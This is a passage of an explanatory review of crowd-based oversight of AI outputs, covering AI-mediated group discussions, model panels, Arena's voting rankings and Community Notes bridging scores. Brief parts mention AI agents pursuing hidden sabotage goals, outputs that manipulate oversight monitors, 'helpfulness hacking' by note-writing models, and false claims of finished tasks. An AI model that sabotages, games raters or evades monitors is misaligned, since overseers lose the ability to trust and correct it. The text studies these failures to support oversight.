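Meanwhile, a language model reads each person's messages and divides 100% of their support among the possible answers, based on what they say, the reasons they give and how they react to challenges. A graph shows participants the support within their own group, and later across the whole crowd. The designers delay the crowd-wide results to limit the influence of early opinions.

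The platform combines everyone's support into one number. If the clinicians could reject or approve the report, each either strongly or weakly, the formula would be

verdict = −2w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄

where w₁ to w₄ are the average shares of support for strong rejection, weak rejection, weak approval and strong approval. A negative number means that the group rejects the report, and a number very close to zero means that it is undecided. If 40% of the support is for strong rejection and 60% for weak approval, the result is −0.2, so the minority wins. That could be useful when the minority has found a real error, but it makes the verdict depend on how well the language model measures conviction.

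Linking the groups also gives up the independence that made the audience experiment work. The four panels there had no contact, so averaging their answers could cancel the differences between them. Linked conversations can spread a persuasive mistake to everyone as well as a correct objection. None of the studies below includes the obvious test, which would compare linked groups with groups that hold the same discussions without AI agents and then pool their answers.

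### Tests against individuals and plain pooling

Researchers from Unanimous AI have compared linked conversations with plain pooling on three different tasks. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, asked people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete visual patterns. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, American football fans picked players for a fantasy team, which scores points based on how its players perform in real games.

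| Task | One person alone | Separate answers pooled | Linked conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs in one jar, 241 people | Off by 55% on average | Off by 25% | Off by 12% |
| IQ test, groups of about 35 | 45.7% correct on average | 64.1% correct | 80.5% correct |
| Fantasy football, 11 weekly groups of 25 to 30 | 77.2 points (median) | 74.2 points | 86.8 points |

The gumball result is the weakest, despite its many participants, because there was only one jar. Even if linked conversations were no better than averaging, they would come closer to the right answer on a single question about half the time.

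The IQ test has more questions, but its pooled score comes from a simulation. The researchers randomly sorted people who had taken the test alone into six subgroups. They took the most popular answer in each subgroup, then the most popular of those six answers. This discards information, since a subgroup that splits three to two counts as much as a unanimous one. A single vote among everyone would probably have done better. Different people took part in the linked conversations, so the two sets of participants may also have differed in ability.

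Still, a fairer vote might not have closed a gap of 16 points. On the harder half of the test, individuals were right 29.5% of the time and the linked groups 70.1%. Voting often fails when most people are wrong, but in a discussion, someone who sees the pattern in a Raven's puzzle can explain it, and others can check the explanation against the picture. Some AI errors, including the invented brain structure, can be explained and checked in the same way. Checking others, such as an outdated drug dose, may require a source that nobody in the chat has.

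The football study pooled individual picks in an unusually poor way, and the result did worse than the median person. It took the most popular player for each of five positions, although the players had to fit within a shared budget. This can produce a team that no individual would have chosen. In two of the 11 weeks, the popular team was over budget and the researchers had to replace players. The linked groups chose one position at a time and knew how much money remained. A vote between complete teams would have been a better comparison. The fans had also picked a team alone before they joined the conversation, so they had some practice.

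### Forecasting basketball games

The 2026 paper reports a longer test with a harder task. Over 12 weeks, groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans predicted which team would beat the point spread in 56 NBA games, using about five minutes of linked conversation for each game. The point spread is a handicap that bookmakers set so that either side has a roughly equal chance. The groups had no clear preference in six games and were right on 31 of the other 50, or 62%.

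Guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), so the result just misses the usual threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 74%, which is compatible with either no skill or a very large advantage.

Each participant made an individual pick before the discussion. Among the 43 people who forecast at least 12 games, average accuracy was 52%, and the groups did better than 36 of them. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how a majority vote of the individual picks would have done, although they had the data to calculate it. If 27 people were each right 52% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 58% of the time. Over 50 games, that is 29 correct forecasts, only two fewer than the linked conversations produced. Real fans probably share many errors, so their vote might have done worse, but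 readers cannot tell from the paper.

The paper also reports 68% accuracy (26 of 38 forecasts) after excluding the 12 games with the least conversation per person, of which the groups got five right. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on the depth of the discussion, and they give a p-value of 0.017 for the remaining games. That value compares the 38 games with guessing and doesn't allow for the choice of cutoff. Comparing the 38 games with the excluded 12 gives a p-value of about 0.17 on Fisher's exact test, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fans may also talk more about games they know more about, in which case the extra conversation would not be what improved the forecasts.

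The comparison with the prediction market Polymarket is also hard to interpret. The paper sets the 68% against the market's 54.8% and says both cover the same games, but no whole number of correct forecasts out of 38 or 50 gives 54.8%.

An organisation could still use the amount of conversation as a warning sign. Before it acts on a verdict, it knows how much the reviewers have said, so it could hold back an output that hardly anyone discussed. It would need to set the cutoff first, then test it on new cases.

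### Errors from the AI that relays the discussion

If an AI agent distorts an argument during AI oversight, people could approve a faulty output, and the distortion would come from the same kind of technology they are supposed to be checking. The same error would do little harm in a discussion among basketball fans.

A clinician might write that the report says "basilar" where it should say "basal". If the agent passes this on as a concern about terminology, the other groups lose the one detail that would let them verify the error. The agent might also judge the point too minor to pass on. An agent based on the same model as the system under review may be particularly likely to overlook the same mistakes.

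Choosing the points that most challenge a group can also mislead it. A group that has correctly approved or rejected a report will keep receiving arguments against its decision, however weak, and its members may then overestimate how much support the other side has.

The language model may also misjudge how strongly each person supports an option. People often express sound objections tentatively, and a model that treats hesitant wording as weak conviction could discount useful contributions. In the chess discussions, groups that found a better move than any member had chosen alone tended to use more hedged language, such as "maybe" or "I think", although the evidence is thin because only 19 discussions had this outcome.

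Models also seem to have trouble judging what a discussion needs. Zhu and colleagues gave three models the beginning of a chess discussion and asked which of six kinds of contribution, such as asking for reasons or exploring alternatives, should come next. In 35% of cases, the best model chose the same kind of helpful contribution that a person had made, compared with 17% for random guessing. This probably underestimates the models, because other contributions might have been just as helpful.

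The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups to agree on, provides some direct evidence of distortion. One language model writes many possible statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose one. Members can then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the revised statements gave minority views too much weight. A similar bias in a review panel would help preserve rare objections but also cause more false alarms.

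Someone could also manipulate the mediator deliberately. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites research in which attacks tailored to an oversight procedure steered weak AI monitors. An AI output under review could similarly contain text that influences the agents in a linked conversation.

Tessler and colleagues propose building fairness into the mediator's design and then checking it continuously with interpretability tools, which examine how a model arrives at its output. They favour an explicit rule for combining people's preferences, because others can inspect and change it. The formula for linked conversations is explicit, but its inputs are a language model's estimates. An organisation could avoid relying on those estimates by asking everyone to vote privately before and after the discussion, and using the agents only to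 carry arguments.

The arguments also need checking. Thinkscape stores the points people raise, so an auditor could compare each relayed remark with the original messages. The organisation could also ask one reviewer to raise a known error and see whether it reaches the other groups intact. Showing the original wording beside the agent's version would let participants notice some distortions themselves.

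Another option is to use the AI only before people talk to one another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 391 three-person groups discussing US policies. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without offering an opinion. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a measure of quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected in writing.

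Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot would make a panel more accurate. Li and colleagues used the same language model as the chatbot and to score the discussions, although they checked its scores against another model's and, for 108 messages, against people's. Participants who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions while talking to it, whereas the others changed theirs during the group discussion. AI can therefore influence the judges even if it is kept out of their discussion.

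### Replacing the people with language models

Paying groups of people to talk is expensive, so some researchers study panels of language models instead. The simplest panels pool answers without discussion. Brenne and Meske collected 960 answers to eight estimation problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that averaging them reduced the error by up to 37 percentage points. This shows that plain pooling can work for models, but the study didn't test what discussion would add.

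Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested discussion among AI models, using a method similar to that of the audience experiment. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered separately, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. They estimated the number of discs in a jar, reviewed machine-learning papers, looked for sabotage by AI agents and forecast football results. On all four tasks, the panel's agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of its members' first answers. In the jar task, discussion also helped more than showing each model the others' estimates.

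The sabotage task is the closest to oversight. The models rated records of 50 tasks carried out by AI agents from 0 to 10 for suspicious behaviour. Half of the tasks involved a hidden malicious goal. In 19 of these 25 sabotage cases, the average agreed rating was closer to the truth than the average of the separate ratings. A panel that became more suspicious of everything would also have improved on those cases, but average ratings of the harmless records stayed below 3. The harmless records were easy to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the panel would raise on harder ones.

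The benefit came from using different models. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tried this. On its own, Google's model beat the mixed panel at the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's beat it at reviewing papers. In the fourth task, sabotage, Anthropic's model had a small lead over the panel that was not statistically significant, while Google's was the least accurate of the three models. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues therefore recommend mixed panels when nobody knows which model is best. But an organisation with enough test cases from its own task could find out, and might then do better with that model alone.

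Carro and colleagues found no such benefit. They had panels of three to seven models judge debates and tried both voting and discussion, but no method significantly improved accuracy, even with more models. In panels of similar judges, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a mistaken minority adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the reverse pattern. The two papers may disagree partly because one measured small improvements in numerical ratings, while the other counted how often judges chose the right statement.

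Model panels are useful for testing the design of a discussion. Researchers can repeat the same case thousands of times, change one rule and see whether correct objections survive. They can also put exact copies of one judge in a group, which is impossible with people. Before hiring clinicians to test a linked-conversation platform, a hospital could use models to check whether the platform's agents lose or distort objections.

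But the results of model panels are a poor guide to how well people would do. In the debate experiments, weighted voting significantly improved the accuracy of human judges but not of model judges. People and models also started with very different knowledge. Before reading a debate, the people judging alone were right 41% of the time, while GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when the researchers had not given it a prior belief. Only experiments with people can show whether a junior doctor would contradict a senior one, or whether reviewers would still read carefully after two hours.

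## Public votes on chatbot answers

Paying people to review AI outputs is expensive, but millions of people compare chatbot answers for free on the website Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then announced its present name on 28 January 2026. Unlike the swarms and most of the panels, Arena's visitors judge text from current AI systems. Their votes continuously update a public ranking of models.

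### How votes become scores

A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The platform chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the result.

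For example, a doctor might paste in her notes on a brain scan and ask for a report. Answer A is long and neatly organised but mentions the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist, while answer B is short and correct. She will probably vote for B if she notices the error, but may well prefer A if she doesn't. Either vote would count equally, because Arena has no reference standard to check it against.

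Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number. On Arena's scale, the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two scores. If model i leads by 100 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), so it should win about 64% of decided comparisons. Small leads mean much less. The table shows the expected share of wins for several leads, and how many direct votes it would take for that share to lie two standard errors above an even split.

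| Lead in points | Expected share of wins | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 19,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

The software chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Each model's score depends on its votes against all its opponents, so the software can compare two models that have never been paired. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B beats C twice as often as it loses, A should beat C six times as often as it loses, or in 86% of votes.

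Elo, the rating system used in chess, uses a similar formula but adjusts scores after every game, so the order of games affects the result. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that Arena's operators chose Bradley–Terry because it gave more stable rankings.

### Agreement between voters and experts

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 paper introducing Chatbot Arena showed that votes on the platform agreed with expert judgement. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because models have since improved a great deal and the public may find their remaining errors harder to spot. Two 2025 studies repeated the comparison on separate platforms with a similar design.

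In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a version of Chatbot Arena for programming, where voters can run the code each model writes. They asked two experienced programmers to judge 470 randomly chosen sessions without seeing the original votes. The programmers had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes per comparison.

In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked models to write code that animates a few dots to look like a person walking, jumping or sitting down. Fifty-three recruited participants voted for the better of two animations, and two researchers who work on language models judged a sample of the same pairs, taken from contests between OpenAI's o3 and two other models.

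| Who agreed with whom | BigCodeArena | Animations: o3 and Qwen3-32B | Animations: o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 80.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 86.0% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

In BigCodeArena, the experts agreed with the voters about as often as with each other. Chance would have produced agreement about half the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 and 0.72 between voters and experts and 0.67 between the experts. Each agreement rate has a margin of error of three or four percentage points, so the study can't show whether experts agreed more with voters or with each other.

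These voters were probably more careful than most of the public. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to vote alongside ordinary visitors, and gave them detailed guidelines. They also discarded conversations in which nobody ran the code or the user made only one request. This left 4,731 votes from more than 14,000 conversations.

The animation study is less favourable to the public, since the experts agreed with each other noticeably more often than with the voters. But the experts specialised in language models, not human movement, so they may have shared habits of judging that had little to do with skill.

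In both studies, agreement was far higher than the 56.8% among researchers comparing research proposals, probably because anyone can see whether a web page works or a figure walks naturally. Agreement on such visible results doesn't show that the public can judge a medical report.

### Reliable rankings and unreliable verdicts

Voters preferred o3's animations to Qwen3-32B's in 61.8% of comparisons, and the two experts did so in 63.2% and 64.7%. Voters and experts disagreed on roughly one in seven comparisons, but their disagreements mostly cancelled out.

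Suppose model A gives the better answer in 64% of comparisons, but voters pick the worse answer 15% of the time at random. A then wins 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.15, or about 60%, of the votes. Its rating lead shrinks from 100 points to about 69, but it still ranks above the other model. However, a hospital that relied on a single vote would have a 15% chance of choosing the worse answer.

Arena also doesn't pool several people's judgements of the same answer, because normally only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answer. A hospital could use the ranking to choose a model, but not to check whether a particular scan report is sound.

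Even the best model in a ranking may not be good enough. When Chen, Deng and colleagues asked ten people to rate the top three models' animations from 1 to 5, most of the ratings were 3 or lower. When voters compared animations of basic movements by models specialised in writing code, they rejected both animations 79.3% of the time.

The usual scoring hides such failures. BigCodeArena treats "both are bad" as a tie, which makes sense for a ranking because neither model beat the other. But for AI oversight, a rejection of both answers is the most important verdict, so an organisation that compares two systems should report separately how often its reviewers reject both.

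Voters also choose the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell when a fluent reply is wrong. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform on long tasks with serious consequences. This goes further than the evidence, since voters in BigCodeArena usually agreed with experts who had tested the code, but the worry is reasonable when voters can't test the answers.

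Code can look right and still fail when run, and Zhuo and colleagues cite studies in which people often misjudged code they had only read. They tested whether seeing the results of running the code helped AI judges, but not whether running it improved people's votes. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human votes 56.7% of the time when it saw only the code, and 62.3% when it also saw the results. Agreement with the human votes rose for 13 of the 15 AI judges.

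People may not test an answer thoroughly even when they have a way to do so. Of the 5,557 recorded sessions in which users tried out a program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a broken button, but probably not to find a calculation that fails only on unusual inputs.

### Length, formatting and tone

People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller platform that scores models in the same way. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to write longer answers with more headings and lists, without making them any more accurate.

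Arena adjusts for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. With one style feature, such as length, the formula becomes

ln(odds that i beats j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' scores on a logarithmic scale, xᵢ and xⱼ are the lengths of their answers, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The gap in length varies between conversations, even when the same two models are compared, so the software can estimate γ and the scores together. Arena adjusts for formatting in the same way, and the adjusted ranking has been its default since May 2025.

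For example, suppose two models are equally good but one writes longer answers, which adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. That model would win 55% of the votes and appear to lead by about 35 points. The adjustment attributes that advantage to length and gives both models the same score.

The adjustment would also penalise an answer that was longer because it included a useful warning. It covers only the features somebody has thought to measure. Arena developed a similar correction for tone after noticing that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive.

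The software also doesn't change any individual judgement. The doctor who chose the long report with the invented brain structure was still wrong, and the software can't detect her mistake.

### Voters become harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether people's standards change as they get used to better AI. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

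Voters press "both are bad" when they find even the better answer unacceptable. The share of such votes can rise because people expect more or notice more flaws, or because the prompts have become harder. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found the same trend after adjusting for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. They also found it when they followed individual voters, and people who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote.

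The evidence that prompts did not become harder is good but incomplete. The data contained difficulty ratings but not the prompts themselves, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the ratings did not capture. The researchers also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

Relative judgements were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, even as voters rejected both answers more often. Voters can compare two answers on the same screen without a fixed idea of what is good enough.

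If the share of AI outputs that an organisation's reviewers reject rises from 15% to 23%, the system may have become worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Stricter reviewers could be an improvement if they are catching more real errors, but the organisation can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether they are.

Mixing in outputs from an old, unchanged system would help separate these explanations. If reviewers also reject more of the old outputs, their standards have probably changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried a version of this by using other models to estimate the monthly change and subtracting it from each model's results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

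Judging models only by how often voters reject both answers can hide progress. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a lead of roughly 220 rating points. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the assumption fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, which suggests a lead of about 105 rating points. The two models' results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of about 73 points.

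Bakshi and colleagues describe the difference with a multiplier k:

ln(odds that i beats j) = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

For unrelated models, k is 1. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed the same way, though less conclusively.

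This is probably because similar models give similar answers, so voters focus on the few details that differ. A version that is slightly better on those details wins more consistently than its overall score would predict. Related models also tie more often, perhaps because many of their answers are too similar for voters to tell apart.

The correction hardly changes the order of the ranking, so someone choosing among models from different developers can mostly ignore it. It matters more to an organisation deciding whether to replace its current model with the next version. That organisation should compare the two models directly.

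A single score also hides differences between tasks. In BigCodeArena, Gemini 2.0 Pro ranked in the middle overall but had the highest win rate for the programming language Rust. A single score also ignores disagreements between groups of voters, which bridging scores take into account.

Small gaps between the top-ranked models deserve particular caution. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a 2026 finding that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that rankings based on a smaller set of expert judgements were substantially more robust than rankings based on public votes.

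### Unequal access for developers

Critics have also questioned whether all developers compete on the same terms. In April 2025, a dispute arose over a Llama 4 model that Meta had entered. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They updated their rules to reinforce their commitment to fair and reproducible evaluations.

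*Why machines will still not rule the world* summarises a broader criticism that Singh and colleagues made in 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. Arena had also shown proprietary models to voters more often than open ones, and had removed fewer proprietary models. This gave the developers of proprietary models more data about what voters like, which they could use to raise their scores without improving their models in general.

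Publishing only the highest-scoring version can inflate a score even if nobody tunes a model to voters' tastes. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually remove this inflation, but they won't remove an advantage gained by learning what voters prefer.

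The critics had a stake in the matter because they had entered their own open model and noticed that voters rarely saw it. In a passage quoted by Willison, they write that they raised this with the operators in November 2024. They believe their questions partly prompted the operators' blog post the following month, which set out the testing policy.

People can also vote dishonestly to raise or lower a model's rank, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) warns that even well-run rankings are vulnerable if they rely on Bradley–Terry.

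### Arena and its expert rankings in 2026

Arena is now a large business. When it changed its name in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October, Arena claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (UA.News).

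Arena's customers include AI labs whose models it ranks. This is a good reason for Arena to publish enough data for outsiders to check the scores, though it doesn't show that the rankings favour those labs.

Arena has also tried to make its rankings more demanding. In November 2025 it launched Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users, and it now offers rankings for particular occupations. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert and general rankings from 1 December 2025. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points and Grok 4.1 had 1465, which gave Claude an expected 49% share of wins against Grok. In the expert ranking they had 1545 and 1440, which raised Claude's expected share to 65%.

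LMArena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the expert ranking also uses different prompts, and harder prompts might widen the gap even if ordinary visitors judged the answers. Having both groups judge the same answers, as Zhuo and colleagues did, would show how much of the gap comes from the experts themselves. Adding questions with known answers would show whether experts also choose the correct answer more often than ordinary visitors.

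Arena's new alignment ranking is more relevant to AI oversight. UA.News reports that it covers unauthorised actions, statements falsely attributed to a source, and false claims to have finished a task. These failures are harder to judge than an awkward answer, because a user who sees only a confident message that the work is done may have no reason to check. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models led, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

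## Rating systems that look for agreement across opposed groups

Arena counts all votes equally, so its ranking mostly reflects the tastes of its largest group of voters. This becomes a problem on topics that divide people. Suppose 80 left-leaning people and 20 right-leaning people review a chatbot's answer about gun control. If everyone on the left approves it and everyone on the right rejects it, the answer gets 80% approval. With the proportions reversed, the same answer would get 20%. Recruiting more people in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

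Twitter ran into this problem with Birdwatch, a programme it launched in January 2021 in which users write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) describe a post that called Joe Biden president "in name only". One user replied in a note that he really was the president, citing the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the Associated Press. Of the 14 people who rated the note, 12 marked those sources as unreliable.

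Twitter's Birdwatch (now Community Notes on X) at first recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Even with this high threshold, one side could get a note recommended by turning up in greater numbers. Twitter then replaced the rule with a bridging score, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

### How the bridging score works

Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, all of them Twitter staff, explain how the software predicts the rating that person u will give note n:

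predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this person is compared with other raters. The viewpoints of the person and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product raises the prediction if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The bridging score is the note's intercept, iₙ, which is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

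The software estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best predict past ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. In practice, people with negative viewpoint numbers tend to rate like left-leaning users, and people with positive ones like right-leaning users.

For example, suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. The table compares two notes and leaves out the penalties the real software applies.

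| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 100% | 75% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0% | 75% |
| Overall approval | 80% | 75% |
| Viewpoint of the note (fₙ) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging score (iₙ) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Note A wins a simple vote, but its bridging score is lower because its viewpoint explains most of its support. For a left-leaning rater, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and for a right-leaning rater, 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so only Note B would have qualified. A note scoring −0.08 or less counted as not helpful, and notes in between needed more ratings.

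The software must also deal with notes that only one side has rated. It penalises large values when it fits the numbers, and in 2022 the penalty on intercepts was five times the penalty on viewpoints. Suppose only left-leaning people rate a note and they all approve it, which puts their approval 0.7 above the average of 0.3. If the raters' viewpoints are fixed at −1, the fit with the smallest penalty attributes five sixths of that difference to the note's viewpoint and the rest to its intercept. The bridging score is then only about 0.12, however many left-leaning people approve.

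Before calculating the final scores, the 2022 version removed people whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many poorly rated notes. Together these filters removed about half the raters. They limit the influence of careless or malicious people, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging scores with the old 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Notes chosen by the old rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by bridging scores made them 41% less likely. Both Republicans and Democrats found the bridging notes more helpful, by about 10 and three percentage points respectively.

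The 41% figure may be too high, because the researchers used the same survey to pick the best of several algorithms. In a second survey of 15,935 people, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%. The smaller reduction may be partly because this survey included some notes that scored too low to appear publicly. The researchers didn't test the old rule again in the second survey.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

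Saeed and colleagues matched posts from the Birdwatch pilot with claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. The professionals had given a clear verdict on 1,793 of the matched posts. The majority of a post's note writers agreed with the professionals on 1,492 of these (83%) and disagreed on 232. Note writers were evenly split on the other 69.

This result is less impressive when we separate the false claims from the true ones. The professionals rated the claims in 1,593 posts as not credible, and the note writers called 93% of those posts misleading. But the note writers also called 170 of the other 200 posts misleading. Calling every post misleading would have matched the professionals' ratings 89% of the time, more often than the note writers did.

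However, the comparison exaggerates the crowd's false alarms. People mostly write notes about posts they already think are misleading, and the professionals had sometimes checked a different claim. One post mocked Biden for thinking he had joined the Senate 120 years ago. The note called the post misleading because Biden had been joking, while the fact-checkers confirmed that he had said it. The data also predate the bridging score and include notes that never became public.

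Later evidence about accuracy is more favourable. In a 2024 study, Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) found that 98.8% of verifiable answers on Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers check claims, agreed with professional fact-checkers.

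But few notes reach the public. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never received one that the system rated helpful. It also cites a report by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared.

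The newest figures are similar. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that in June 2026 about 10.4% of human-written notes were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The other four in five had no verdict, even though these figures exclude undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

Notes on divisive topics are the least likely to appear, because a note needs support from both sides. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study that ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. In these simulations, even a small share of raters who marked down notes from their political opponents could keep helpful notes from appearing. The bridging score prevents one side from publishing a note alone, but it also makes it easier for one side to block a note.

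Requiring approval from both sides can help or hurt AI oversight, depending on what people are rating. If they rate an AI system's answer, the rule is cautious, and few bad answers will get through. If they rate an objection to the answer, as they do with notes on normal X posts, the rule is lax, because one side can block a correct objection and the faulty answer stays up.

Reaching a verdict on a note is also slow. Mohammadi and colleagues review studies that found an average delay of 15 hours in one case and 24 in another. After 15 hours, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Such a delay would matter less when people review standard answers that a chatbot will give many times.

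### Crowds that approve or reject AI-written notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose Community Notes. People still decide which notes appear, so the program is a rare large-scale case of a crowd approving or rejecting AI-written text before the public sees it.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for X, set out this division of work in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* shortly before the launch. They argue that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, not who writes it. AI and human notes therefore go into the same pool, and the same bridging score applies to both.

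Li and colleagues also propose using the ratings to train the AI writers. A model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, estimate its bridging score from those predictions, and reward the writer for high scores. The AI could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They warn that this could get worse as models improve at building a case for almost any claim. They also worry that AI notes could overwhelm the raters, discourage human writers and start to sound alike.

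X limits the number of notes through a quota based on past verdicts. An AI writer must first produce 50 test notes that pass automated checks for working links, abusive language and opinionated writing. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A writer with 15 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 80 undecided notes has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500. An organisation could similarly limit how many cases an AI system handles until its reviewers have approved enough of its earlier work.

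Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast researched each post and GPT-5 mini wrote the notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), they use 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

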